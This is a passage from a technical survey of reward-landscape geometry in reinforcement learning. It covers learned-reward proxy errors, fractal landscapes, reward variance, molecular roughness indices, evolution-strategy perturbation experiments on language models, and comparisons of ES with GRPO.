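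The failure rule needs changing for a learned reward, because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. If the most common score is 2 and an update lowers it to 0.5, the update counts as a failure because 0.5 is less than half of 2. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the training, but the same update then lowers the score from 12 to 10.5 and no longer counts as a failure. A better rule would count an update as a failure if it loses more than half of the policy's gain over the starting model.

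Detecting rare failures also requires sampling many updates. If one update in 1,000 fails, a sample of 1,000 updates will contain no failures about 37% of the time. The distribution of outcomes depends on the size of the updates, so a narrow distribution may reflect a low learning rate.

Random perturbations of fixed length allow a fairer comparison between algorithms. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* measures the radius at which half of 64 perturbed copies can no longer solve the task. This radius was 2.2 to 5.7 times as large for ES as for PPO, depending on the thresholds. The measurement included only policies that solved the task before being perturbed, which excluded 27% of PPO's checkpoints on the last five tasks but 3% of those from a genetic algorithm.

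### Narrowing the distribution during training

Estimating a post-update distribution throughout training takes a great deal of computation. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) tried a substitute that needs less. They replaced PPO's critic, a second network trained to predict the return, with one that predicts a whole distribution of returns. They then penalised the policy when that distribution was lopsided (high skewness) or had heavy tails (high kurtosis). The table gives the standard deviation of the post-update returns on four simulated robots, averaged over ten runs.

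| Robot | PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Kurtosis penalty | Critic–return correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 | 0.74 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 | 0.50 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 | 0.20 |

The penalty narrowed the distribution by about three quarters on Hopper and Walker2D but widened it by more than half on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues argue that the penalty helps when the critic's predictions track the returns poorly. On HalfCheetah the predictions track the returns well, so ordinary PPO is already stable.

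The direction of the results fits this explanation, but there are only four tasks. Ant and Hopper have almost the same critic–return correlation, yet the spread fell by 27% on one and 75% on the other. The standard deviation also combines rare collapses with ordinary variation, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from preventing collapses.

### Roughness at every scale

A smooth landscape with pits has a well-defined slope almost everywhere. In 2023, Wang and colleagues showed that chaotic dynamics can produce a fractal landscape, which is worse because it remains rough however closely one looks.

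The earlier bound on J comes from the way trajectories separate. Take two deterministic policies whose weights differ by a small amount δ. After t steps, the gap between their trajectories is about δe^(λt), where the separation rate λ is known as the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is greater than −log γ, this gap grows faster than the discount γ^t shrinks it. The growth stops after about T = log(1/δ)/λ steps, when the trajectories are as far apart as the system allows. From then on, the two policies collect unrelated rewards, and the remaining difference in J is roughly proportional to

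γ^T = δ^p, with p = −log γ/λ.

The Hölder exponent p is the power of δ in the bound. The ratio of the change in J to δ normally approaches the slope as δ shrinks, but when p is below 1, it can keep growing. With p = 0.43, for example, making δ a million times smaller can make the ratio about 2,600 times larger. If J varies as much as the bound allows, the ratio has no finite limit, so there is no gradient to estimate.

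A large λ doesn't prove that a landscape is fractal. If every state has the same cost, J is flat however chaotic the system is. An unstable balance point can also produce a large λ without chaos. In one of the paper's examples, a state at exactly zero stays there while any other state grows until it reaches a limit, which creates a single sharp cusp rather than a fractal. If the state doubles at each step and γ is 0.9, p is 0.15, and moving the starting state a millionth away from zero raises the total cost from 0 to about 1.4, out of a possible 10.

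The earlier test, which plots log variance against log σ, estimates p directly. Wang and colleagues found a slope far below 2 on Hopper. When they plotted J along an estimated gradient, the curve was almost straight at γ = 0.8 and visibly rough at 0.9, and it had no clear slope at 0.99.

They summed only the first 1,000 steps of each trajectory, so the sum has a gradient if the dynamics are smooth. But with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that gradient could reach 10^39, which is too large for any optimiser to use. The anchors were random weights, so these results describe untrained policies, whereas the noisy neighbourhoods came from policies in training.

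A landscape with scattered jumps can also look like a fractal in the slope test. When averaged over many anchors, the jumps give a slope of about 1 (an apparent p of 0.5), which is close to the acrobot's slope of 0.86. The earlier interval-halving test can distinguish the two cases.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a chatbot, because a chatbot's responses are finite. The slope test uses only scores, so it would also work with a reward model, given the earlier noise correction.

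## Compare the learned reward's landscape with the true one

To find out whether climbing the proxy J_φ also raises the true objective J, the experimenter has to compare the two surfaces. The comparison starts by writing the proxy as the true objective plus an error:

J_φ(θ) = constant + βJ(θ) + E(θ).

The constant and the factor β convert J into the reward model's units. E(θ) is the amount by which the reward model overrates the policy with weights θ, or underrates it if E is negative. Because E averages over all of that policy's responses, errors on individual responses can cancel. Like J, E is a landscape over the weights, with its own variance and correlation length.

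### Score the same policies twice

The experimenter takes one walk and scores every policy on it with both the reward model and the true objective. This adds little work when the true objective is a checkable answer or a simulator's return. Human judgement is far too slow for thousands of steps, so researchers often use a stronger reward model instead. The stronger model may share some mistakes with the one under test, and those mistakes won't appear in E.

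Noise can distort this comparison in two ways. If both scores come from the same responses, a lucky response raises both, and the objectives look more alike than they are. Noise in J alone makes the fitted β too small, which leaves part of the true objective in E. Splitting the prompts into two halves, A and B, solves both problems:

1. Estimate β as the covariance between J_φ on half A and J on half B, divided by the covariance between J on half A and J on half B.
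2. At each point, subtract β times J from J_φ, separately for each half. This gives two noisy copies of E.
3. For J and for E, apply the earlier two-sample check: compute the covariance between half A at one point and half B s steps later, then fit a correlation length.

This β makes E uncorrelated with J at the same point, but E may still be correlated with J at nearby points. You can check this by multiplying J's covariance at each lag by β² and adding E's covariance at that lag. If the sum doesn't match the covariance of J_φ at that lag, J and E aren't independent.

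The experimenter can also use the same scores to check whether J_φ and J tend to rise and fall together. For pairs of policies a fixed distance apart, they correlate the change in J_φ with the change in J, again using opposite halves, and repeat this at several distances.

### Close in value, far apart in direction

An invented landscape shows why the change matters as well as the value. Let β = 1, and let J and E be independent smooth random surfaces. In each, the correlation between two points a distance d apart is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the correlation length. J has variance 1 and ℓ = 1, and E has variance 0.05 and ℓ = 0.1.

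The correlation between the values of J_φ and J is 1/√1.05, or 0.98. By this measure, the proxy is almost perfect.

To compare slopes, start with the average squared difference between two points on a surface with variance v. It is 2v(1 − exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))), which is close to vd²/ℓ² when d is small. Dividing by d² gives the variance of the slope in any one direction:

slope variance = v/ℓ².

This is 1 for J and 0.05/0.01 = 5 for E. The slopes of E therefore have five times the variance of the slopes of J, and the correlation between the slopes of J_φ and J is only 1/√(1 + 5) ≈ 0.41.

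In a space with many dimensions, 0.41 is also the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so they point about 66 degrees apart. Along a random direction, the proxy's slope has the wrong sign 37% of the time. A short step along the proxy's gradient raises J 41% as much as a step of the same length along J's own gradient would, and J rises only a sixth as much as the proxy does.

The agreement improves as the policies move further apart:

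| Distance between two policies | Correlation between the changes in J_φ and J |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.98 |

So the usefulness of this proxy depends on how it is used. Picking the policy with the highest proxy score from many widely separated ones gives 98% of the true improvement that picking by J would give. An optimiser taking steps of 0.01 gets much worse guidance from the same reward model, because the proxy and J can have similar values but slope in different directions.

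The overall correlation length barely reveals the problem, since the correlation falls to 1/e at a distance of 1.41 for J and 1.38 for J_φ. Weinberger's formula is much more sensitive because it uses neighbouring points. With steps of 0.1, it gives 200 steps for J and 42 for J_φ. A gap between short-range and long-range estimates is therefore a sign that the proxy has fine structure, but you can only tell whether that structure is error by scoring J.

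Conversely, if E has the same variance as J but a correlation length of 10, the proxy's values correlate with J's at only 0.71, while their slopes correlate at 0.995. This proxy looks much worse on a scatter plot, but its slopes are almost perfect for choosing small steps. Its error matters when an optimiser moves far from its starting point.

These figures depend on the assumptions. If E is jagged at every scale, its slope has no finite variance, and the agreement in direction keeps falling as the steps get shorter. Isotropy is doubtful for neural networks, since E and J may be sensitive to different weights. Independence is doubtful near a trained policy, because training on J_φ favours weights where E happens to be high. The calculation also uses exact gradients, and sampling noise would reduce the agreement further.

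Agreement in values can also fail when the policy moves to new behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions a base policy visits. In traffic control, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. They found that optimising the proxy broke this correlation in four realistic environments, including chatbot training. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a learned reward by the true reward of the policy it produces, because prediction error on the original data isn't enough.

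### Proxies that are smoother than the truth

The proxy in the example is rougher than the true reward, but a proxy can also be smoother. The evidence comes from two older studies of simulated robots, neither of which used a reward model trained on human preferences.

PPO and its predecessor TRPO maximise a surrogate objective, which uses data from the old policy to estimate how much better a new policy's actions would be. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) plotted the surrogate and the true reward for a simulated humanoid, along the direction of the actual update and along a random direction. The two surfaces were fairly well aligned early in training. Later in training, with the then standard roughly 2,000 samples per update, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. Using several orders of magnitude more samples largely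 fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO.

This is weak evidence that the proxy was smoother. The true surface looked jagged when Ilyas and colleagues estimated it from few samples but was relatively smooth with many. The plots do show that two objectives can agree at one stage of training and point in different directions at another, so a comparison at a single checkpoint isn't enough.

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) give stronger evidence in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*. They used behaviour cloning, training a network to copy the actions of an expert controlling a simulated two-legged walker. Training minimised the difference between the network's actions and the expert's at each time step, and the researchers separately measured the return over runs of 1,000 steps. Across individual updates, the return could vary by more than half of its maximum, while the training loss varied by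 less than 1% of its range.

They started from a checkpoint and scored a grid of 40,401 policies along two gradient directions, each from a different batch of data. The loss was nearly linear across the grid, but the return was jagged. In places the return changed by at least 20,000 per unit of weight distance, compared with about 50 for the loss. The return and the loss have different units, so it is fairer to compare their swings as a share of each one's range.

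Evaluation noise can't explain the jaggedness, because the simulator and the policies were deterministic and every policy ran from the same 20 starting positions. Some of the fine structure might still average out over more starting positions, just as structure from a fixed set of prompts can. A policy that samples its actions would also have a smoother return.

Block and colleagues attribute the swings to feedback, which makes small errors in the robot's actions grow over a run, much as nearby trajectories separate in a chaotic system. The one-step loss measures each action separately, so it doesn't capture this growth. In their simplest model, the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, but the return drops abruptly a small distance from the loss's minimum. Noisy updates near the minimum repeatedly cross that point, which changes the return sharply but barely affects the loss.

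A running average of the weights stayed on the good side of such edges much more often. For one transformer imitator, the return varied by 0.56 of the expert's return during the middle half of training, and averaging cut this range to 0.10. The researchers also trained language models with 270 million weights on short stories. Models a few updates apart sometimes continued the same story differently, even when they always chose the most probable token. The study had no reward for the stories, so these differences show a change in behaviour but not necessarily in quality.

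The example's independence assumption fails when the proxy is smooth and the true objective is jagged. For J_φ to be smooth where J is jagged, E has to cancel J's fine structure, so changes in E and J are negatively correlated over short distances. The covariance check will detect this, whereas adding the two slope variances would make the proxy look rougher than the true objective.

### Accurate but flat

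A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still be slow to learn from. Benchmarks usually score reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs they rank in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) shows that training speed also depends on reward variance, the variance of the scores the reward model gives to one policy's responses to the same prompt.

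For a single prompt, the policy gradient is the covariance between a response's score and ∇log π_θ, because ∇log π_θ averages to zero. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so if the scores hardly vary, the slope is small in every direction, however well the reward ranks the responses.

A small slope at the start wouldn't guarantee slow training if the slope could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by proving that the higher derivatives are small too. Their theorem says that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

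C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum time tenfold. Training maximises the reward model's score, but the minimum applies to progress on any reward, including the true one. C depends on the size of the improvement, the length of the responses, the KL penalty and the network. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

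Suppose a policy chooses between two responses and gives the better one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If the reward model scores the better one higher by g, the reward variance is g²p(1 − p) and the slope of J_φ is gp(1 − p). With g = 1 and p = 0.5, both are 0.25. Reducing g to 0.1 leaves the ranking perfect but cuts the slope to 0.025. Keeping g at 1 but starting from a policy with p = 0.001 cuts the slope to about 0.001, so the same reward model can produce very different slopes for different policies.

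The paper proves both effects for policies with a separate parameter for every possible response. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward if the model gives almost equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. Training with an almost completely inaccurate model can raise it quickly if the model gives a much higher score to one good response that the policy already produces fairly often. Which of two reward models works better can also depend on the starting policy.

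For the main experiment, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Pythia-2.8B and used ArmoRM, a published reward model, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the ground-truth scores while keeping the ranking. They put all the scores on a common scale, so the variances below are comparable. The table leaves out two intermediate models.

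| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the proxy and at 0.83 with the increase in the ground truth. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28 with the increase in the ground truth. The compressed model raised the ground truth much more slowly than the less accurate models. During the first couple of passes, training on a learned proxy even worked better than training directly on the ground truth. With longer training, the ground truth levelled off sooner under a proxy and could start to fall.

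The paper's rank correlations come from only six reward models, so the exact coefficients mean little. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so their effects can't be separated. The compressed model is stronger evidence because it has the same ranking as the ground truth but less variance. Since the ground truth is itself a reward model, the experiment doesn't show how human judgement of the responses would have changed.

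High variance alone didn't ensure real improvement. In a second experiment, which used public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every starting policy and increased the proxy the most, but its low accuracy kept it from producing the largest increase in the ground truth.

Flatness and ruggedness are different faults. In the two-response example, J_φ is a single smooth curve with no ripple, but it can still be very flat. Scaling down every score flattens it further and leaves the correlation length unchanged. On a flat surface, the slope is too small for fast progress or too small to detect through the noise. A rugged surface can have steep slopes, but each slope is informative only over a short distance.

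The experimenter can get the reward variance without extra work. Sida Wang's b, the part of the evaluation noise that comes from different answers to the same prompt, is the reward variance averaged over prompts. A low b therefore makes J_φ easier to measure but can make it slower to climb. Because b changes with the policy, it is worth reporting for every checkpoint.

A flat learned reward can be accurate. *SLOPE* (2026) plots the rewards that three robot-learning methods predict over a set of states, and one surface is almost flat. The plot includes only states whose true reward is zero, so an accurate model should be flat there. The paper's own method produces a more varied surface, which the paper presents as a clearer signal for learning. As with the compressed ground truth, a reward's accuracy is separate from how easy it is to climb.

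### Learned scores for molecules and proteins

Chemists and biologists have directly measured and altered the roughness of design landscapes. These landscapes are defined over molecules or protein sequences, so only some of the lessons apply to policy weights.

Aldeghi, Graff and colleagues (2022), in *Roughness of Molecular Property Landscapes and Its Impact on Modellability*, introduced a roughness index called ROGI. It needs a set of molecules, a property value for each one and the distances between them, with the values and distances scaled to run from 0 to 1. The calculation groups molecules that lie within a distance t of one another, replaces each value by its group's average, and records the standard deviation σ_t of the results. As t grows from 0 to 1, the groups merge and σ_t falls from its original value σ₀ to zero. The index is

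ROGI = ∫ 2(σ₀ − σ_t) dt, for t from 0 to 1.

If similar molecules have very different values, averaging even small groups of them removes most of the variation, so the index is high. The index is 0 for a flat landscape and 1 if all nearest neighbours have values at opposite extremes.

The researchers tested whether ROGI predicts a model's error on molecules held out of its training data. Across 12 drug-safety and drug-absorption datasets, ROGI's correlation with that error was between 0.88 and 0.99 for all five types of model. On 30 drug-activity datasets, the correlation was 0.56 to 0.89 when the researchers described each molecule with a list of chemical properties, but only 0.15 to 0.39 when they used binary codes for molecular fragments.

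The link between roughness and prediction error probably carries over to reward models. If people's judgements change sharply between similar responses, a reward model will need more comparisons to learn them and is likely to make larger errors. A roughness index over responses could show that E is likely to be large before any policy training. It wouldn't give E's correlation length over weights, because the policy averages over its responses.

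Applying ROGI directly to randomly perturbed policies would fail. Aldeghi and colleagues point out that the index is zero when all the points are equally far apart, whatever their values. Independent random perturbations in a space with billions of dimensions are almost equally far apart. If each has length R, almost every pair is about 1.4R apart. ROGI would then be close to zero, indicating a smooth surface, even if neighbouring policies had unrelated rewards. A few broken policies would also lower the index by stretching the range of values.

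ROGI doesn't measure how hard a landscape is to optimise either. A landscape with a few excellent molecules among many bad ones has the same ROGI as one with a few bad molecules among many excellent ones, even though finding a good molecule is far easier in the second. The paper says that measuring optimisation difficulty would require substantial changes to the index.

Kirjner, Samusevich and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Protein Optimization with Smoothed Fitness Landscapes*, went further and smoothed the learned score before searching it. They started with a few thousand proteins of low or moderate fitness and trained a network to predict fitness from the amino-acid sequence. They then:

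1. mutated the known sequences at random until they had 250,000, using the network to fill in the missing fitness values;
2. linked each sequence to the sequences that differ from it by the fewest edits;
3. replaced the fitness values Y with smoothed values (I + γL)^(−1)Y, where I is the identity matrix and L is the graph Laplacian;
4. trained a new network on the smoothed values and searched for sequences with high predicted fitness.

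Stadler's elementary landscapes are defined using the Laplacian. Smoothing multiplies each component by 1/(1 + γλ), where λ is large for components that change quickly between neighbours. With γ = 1, a component with λ = 0.1 keeps 91% of its size, while one with λ = 10 keeps 9%.

The table shows results on the harder versions of two tasks. The GFP task is to make a fluorescent protein brighter, and the AAV task is to improve a virus shell's ability to package DNA. Fitness is scaled so that 0 is the lowest known value and 1 is the highest.

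| Search method | GFP | GFP, smoothed | AAV | AAV, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided sampling | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Adaptive sampling (CbAS) | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Greedy search (AdaLead) | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Conservative models (CoMs) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Gradient-guided sampling gained the most, as the signal-plus-error example suggests. In a one-dimensional version of that example, averaging the proxy over a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.2 raises the correlation between slopes from 0.41 to 0.91, but the correlation between values only from 0.98 to 0.99. Smoothing helps because it removes much more of the error's slope than of the signal's.

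The smoothed protein models fitted their training data less closely but predicted unseen sequences better. But too much smoothing can remove real structure, and γ = 10 made the AAV results worse. Kirjner and colleagues tested no proteins in the laboratory, and the fitness values in the table came from another network trained on the full dataset. That network had the same design as the ones that guided the search, so it may share some of their errors.

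The idea of accepting a worse fit to the training data in exchange for a more useful slope could apply to reward models, but the details transfer less well. A protein search edits the sequence directly, so the learned score is the surface it climbs. A language model's weights affect the score only through randomly sampled responses, which already smooths J_φ somewhat. Edit distance is also a poor guide to meaning in text. Adding the word "not" can reverse the correct score, and smoothing across that edit would blur a distinction the reward model needs.

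### The missing measurement

No published study appears to give a correlation length for a learned reward model over policy weights. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of a learned reward's scores across one policy's outputs, which indicates how flat the surface can be at that point but not how quickly it changes elsewhere. ROGI and the protein work measure ruggedness over designs rather than policy weights.

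The closest measurement seems to be in *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer*, which includes autocorrelation length among its landscape statistics for linear control policies. The policies have 3 to 108 parameters and are scored by simulator return. The paper also correlates the landscapes' fitness–distance correlation with how much of the search history a learned optimiser uses. The abstract gives the result as 0.112 across seven environments, but the introduction gives 0.738.

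Without a measurement on a real reward model, nobody knows whether the error in a typical learned reward varies over shorter or longer distances than the true objective does. In the invented examples, that difference alone determines whether the proxy's gradient is mostly error or almost exactly right.

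## Measure the reward around a language model's weights

The ES study by Dailey and colleagues comes close to measuring ruggedness on a model with billions of weights. Its reward comes from a program that checks the model's answers to either 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles or Countdown problems, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The same sampling design would work with a learned reward model in place of the checker.

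### Three hundred directions, nine distances

The researchers trained the model for 500 steps on each task and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. At each checkpoint they scored the same 300 random directions at nine distances, from σ = 0.0001 to σ = 0.002 per weight, or about 8 to 167 in total length. Training used σ = 0.001 (a length of 84).

Around the starting model, where the mean reward stayed roughly constant, the spread among the 300 copies grew roughly in proportion to distance. To see what this means for the correlation length, take the idealised landscape with variance V and correlation exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)). Two copies at distance R from the anchor in random directions are about 1.4R apart, and the standard deviation among many such copies is

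√(V(1 − exp(−R²/ℓ²))), which is close to √V R/ℓ while R is well below ℓ.

Proportional growth therefore suggests that all nine distances were short compared with the correlation length ℓ in random directions. If the growth stays within 10% of a straight line out to a distance of 167, ℓ must be at least about 250. The data give no upper limit on ℓ, because doubling both √V and ℓ gives the same line. To estimate ℓ itself, an experimenter would have to keep increasing the distance until the spread levels off.

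Later in training the mean reward fell with distance, and by step 500 the Sudoku copies at σ = 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the checkpoint. The mean can fall on a stationary landscape too, because random neighbours of an unusually high point score lower on average, and training had moved the model to a high point. But on a stationary landscape, every checkpoint should lose the same share of its lead over the landscape's average at a given distance. If models far away in weight space are broken and score about zero, the starting model should have lost the same percentage of its reward as the trained one, but it lost almost nothing. The landscape therefore doesn't look stationary, and a correlation length pooled over the checkpoints could be misleading for all of them.

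Dailey and colleagues also tested whether a direction that scores well at one distance also scores well at another. At steps 200 and 500 of the Sudoku run, rewards at small and large distances were correlated, even where the copies at the large distance did worse than their parent. The correlation weakened as the gap between the two distances grew, but mostly stayed positive.

This is nearly an autocorrelation, and it could supply the missing correlation length. On the idealised landscape, the correlation between rewards at distances a and b along the same directions is

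(e^(ab/ℓ²) − 1) / √((e^(a²/ℓ²) − 1)(e^(b²/ℓ²) − 1)).

V cancels, so ℓ is the only unknown. If a is a tenth of b, the correlation is 0.95 when b is half of ℓ, 0.80 when b equals ℓ, and 0.33 when b is twice ℓ. The paper doesn't report a correlation length from this or any other fit. Such a fit would need a nugget, which lowers all these correlations, and a separate length for each checkpoint.

Some of the observed correlation may also come from curvature. If the reward curves down less along one direction than along the others, that direction scores relatively well at every distance, even though moving along it doesn't improve the model. Scoring each direction on both sides of the checkpoint, as in the earlier probe for isotropy, would separate slope from curvature.

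The evidence for a nugget is the fine variation in Sudoku accuracy along a random direction. Dailey and colleagues treated this variation as observation noise. They plotted accuracy on 800 problems and on 50. If different problems change from right to wrong at unrelated points along the direction, the standard deviation of the fine variation, σ_ξ, should be about four times as large with 50 problems as with 800.

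### How worse copies improve their parent

Early in training, a sizable share of the copies scored higher than their parent. Partway through, that share fell to about zero, yet the parent kept improving. Dailey and colleagues call this the evolution strategies paradox. They also observed it with the language model OLMo 2 7B and with a 60,000-weight image classifier that started from random weights, so the effect requires neither a language model nor pretraining.

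Part of the explanation is that ES uses only relative scores. All the perturbations have almost the same length, so curvature lowers their scores by similar amounts. Subtracting the population mean removes this shared loss. A perturbed copy that scores 42 when the population averages 40 still pulls the update in its direction, even if the unperturbed model scored 60.

The update is also much shorter than the perturbations it combines. Averaging N copies leaves random movement of length α√(d/N), where d is the number of weights. With α = 0.0005 and N = 30, this length is about 7.6, an eleventh of a perturbation's length. The loss from curvature grows with the square of the length, so the update loses only 1/120 as much as a typical copy.

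Suppose the copies average 12 points below their parent, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the slope alone would produce a standard deviation of 1 point. Every copy will almost certainly do worse than the parent. The update loses 12/120 = 0.1 points to curvature. Because the slope accounts for half the standard deviation, the update moves α/2 = 0.00025 uphill on average. That is a quarter of σ and gains 0.25 points, so the parent improves by a net 0.15 points.

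To test this account, Dailey and colleagues generated 30 independent updates at each of several population sizes. The average improvement rose with population size and levelled off at about 30 copies, while the updates kept getting shorter. They also tried taking only the best of 30 copies and shrinking its perturbation to the length of a normal update. The model still improved, but more slowly than with the weighted average, so combining perturbations helps beyond just shrinking them.

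With σ = 0.0001 or 0.00025, more copies scored higher than their parent, which avoided the paradox, but the model learned much more slowly than with σ = 0.001.

### The best perturbation size

The reason is a trade-off between noise and curvature. Near θ, Dailey and colleagues model the score of copy i as

R_i = J(θ) + σg·ε_i − ½σ² ε_iᵀQε_i + σ_ξ ξ_i.

Here g is the slope, Q is a matrix of downward curvatures, and ξ_i is standard normal noise. Across the population, these terms contribute three separate amounts of variance:

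- The slope contributes σ²‖g‖².
- Differences in curvature contribute ½σ⁴ tr(Q²), where tr(Q²) is the sum of the squared curvatures along perpendicular directions.
- Fine structure and evaluation noise contribute σ_ξ².

ES divides the scores by their total standard deviation, so the average distance it moves uphill in one update is

α‖g‖ / √(‖g‖² + ½σ² tr(Q²) + σ_ξ²/σ²).

Increasing σ shrinks the noise term and enlarges the curvature term. The denominator is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

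σ* = (2σ_ξ²/tr(Q²))^(1/4).

Below σ*, noise hides the differences between good and bad directions, and above it, curvature hides them. The best size, σ*, grows only as the square root of the noise, σ_ξ, so using 50 problems instead of 800, which increases the noise fourfold, would double σ*.

Dailey and colleagues tried a range of σ values on Sudoku and compared performance after 300 steps. The smallest and largest values performed worse, as the model predicts. The researchers leave estimating the noise and curvature during a run to future work. Their experiments therefore support the existence of a best σ more than the formula's prediction of its value.

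On the idealised landscape, the formula can be rewritten in terms of the correlation length. With D weights, tr(Q²) is about D²V/ℓ⁴, and the best total perturbation length becomes

R* = ℓ(2σ_ξ²/V)^(1/4).

With a nugget of 1% of V, this is 0.38ℓ. Real networks aren't isotropic, so the result is a rough guide at most.

The same model predicts how far the copies fall below their parent. Their average loss is ½σ² tr(Q). At σ*, dividing by the standard deviation of their scores gives

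½√(r_eff(1 − ρ²)), with r_eff = (tr Q)²/tr(Q²),

where ρ² is the share of the variance that comes from the slope. The effective rank r_eff is the participation ratio from the earlier discussion of isotropy, which is roughly the number of curved directions. Losses from many curved directions add up in proportion to their number, but differences between copies grow only as its square root. This is why the whole population can end up below the parent.

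With an effective rank of 100 and ρ² = 0.1, the average copy is 4.7 standard deviations below the parent, and each copy has about one chance in a million of beating it. With an effective rank of 4, the gap is 0.95 standard deviations, and about one copy in six beats the parent.

The gap also gives a lower limit on the effective rank. The variance due to curvature can't exceed the total variance, so a gap of G standard deviations implies an effective rank of at least 2G², whatever σ is. If the copies average 5 standard deviations below their parent, the effective rank is at least 50. A small gap doesn't imply that few directions are curved, because upward and downward curvatures can cancel. The mean was nearly flat around the starting model, so tr(Q) must have been close to zero there, which makes the effective rank close to zero however many directions are curved.

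### What surrounds the pretrained weights

If randomly perturbed copies often beat the starting model, good models may be common around it. *Neural Thickets* makes this argument for pretrained language models. It defines solution density as the probability that a random perturbation raises the score by at least m. At σ = 0.005 per weight, the density rose steadily with model size among Qwen 2.5 models. The copies were mostly specialists. Those that did best on one task often did worse on others, and this tendency also grew with model size.

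The finding is compatible with the paradox because the anchors differ. *Neural Thickets* samples around models before task training, and Dailey and colleagues found that good copies disappeared as task training progressed. The trend with size is harder to interpret because the same σ may change a small model's behaviour much more than a large one's. Part of the trend could therefore reflect differences in how robust the models are to random weight changes.

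In *Neural Thickets*, RandOpt selects copies of the model (usually the best 50 of several thousand) and combines their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO, though some of the gain came from formatting. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model gained 19.0 percentage points from correcting the format of answers that were already right and 12.3 points from solving problems it had previously got wrong.

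Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced these gains without changing any weights. They added a random number to each possible next token's logit, the score a language model gives a token before choosing one, and kept these numbers the same for every position and every problem. They then selected and voted as in RandOpt. The table shows accuracy on Countdown, with 5,000 candidates and 50 voters for both kinds of perturbation. The last column shows the accuracy of a vote among 50 ordinary random samples from the unmodified model, with no selection.

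| Model | Unmodified | Perturbed weights | Perturbed logits | Samples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.3% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13.7% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 56.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

The two kinds of perturbation were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 comparisons across seven tasks and four models, and each was better in three of the other six. Voting among ordinary samples did about as well for the 3B and 7B models in the table. Selection mattered more for the smaller models, whose typical answers were too unreliable for voting to correct.

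An ensemble's accuracy is poor evidence about a landscape because the vote of 50 models doesn't correspond to any single point in weight space. When Dufour and colleagues tested individual OLMo copies, the best one gained 11 points on the 200 problems used to select it but only 2.4 points on new ones. Luck could account for most of the difference. Among 1,000 copies whose scores differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would score nearly 10 points above average. The same luck would inflate an estimate of solution density based on a small set of problems.

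The selected copies did not point towards a common region, as their directions were almost as unrelated as random ones. Selection also gave very little benefit that carried over to new problems. The selected copies averaged 69.7% on held-out problems, compared with 69.4% for random copies and 67.7% for the unmodified model.

The reply doesn't settle what the surrounding landscape looks like, and Dufour and colleagues say that useful structure may still exist there. They argue that a small change to the weights acts mainly by shifting the logits. In a test on OLMo, a linear approximation of that shift reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the most probable token at σ = 0.001, 47% at σ = 0.004 and 25% at σ = 0.006. *Neural Thickets* measured solution density at σ = 0.005, where the linear approximation is largely inaccurate. The experiments with perturbed logits also covered only models with at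 most 7 billion weights.

The logit offsets are parameters too, one for each token in the vocabulary. Perturbing them searches a different and much smaller landscape, and the success of this search shows that RandOpt's gains don't require special structure among billions of weights.

### Similar accuracy, very different distances

Trained models also provide information about the reward around a language model's weights. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* compares ES with GRPO on a 4-billion-weight Qwen 3 model and four tasks. After 300 steps, ES scored 78.6% on Countdown and 76.5% on chemistry questions, compared with 74.5% and 74.9% for GRPO. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 ES steps per task. After the first task, ES had moved the weights a total distance of 87.3, whereas GRPO had moved them 1.0.

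Nearly all of the ES movement was random drift. If every update is independent noise, the distance after T steps should be

α√(Td/N).

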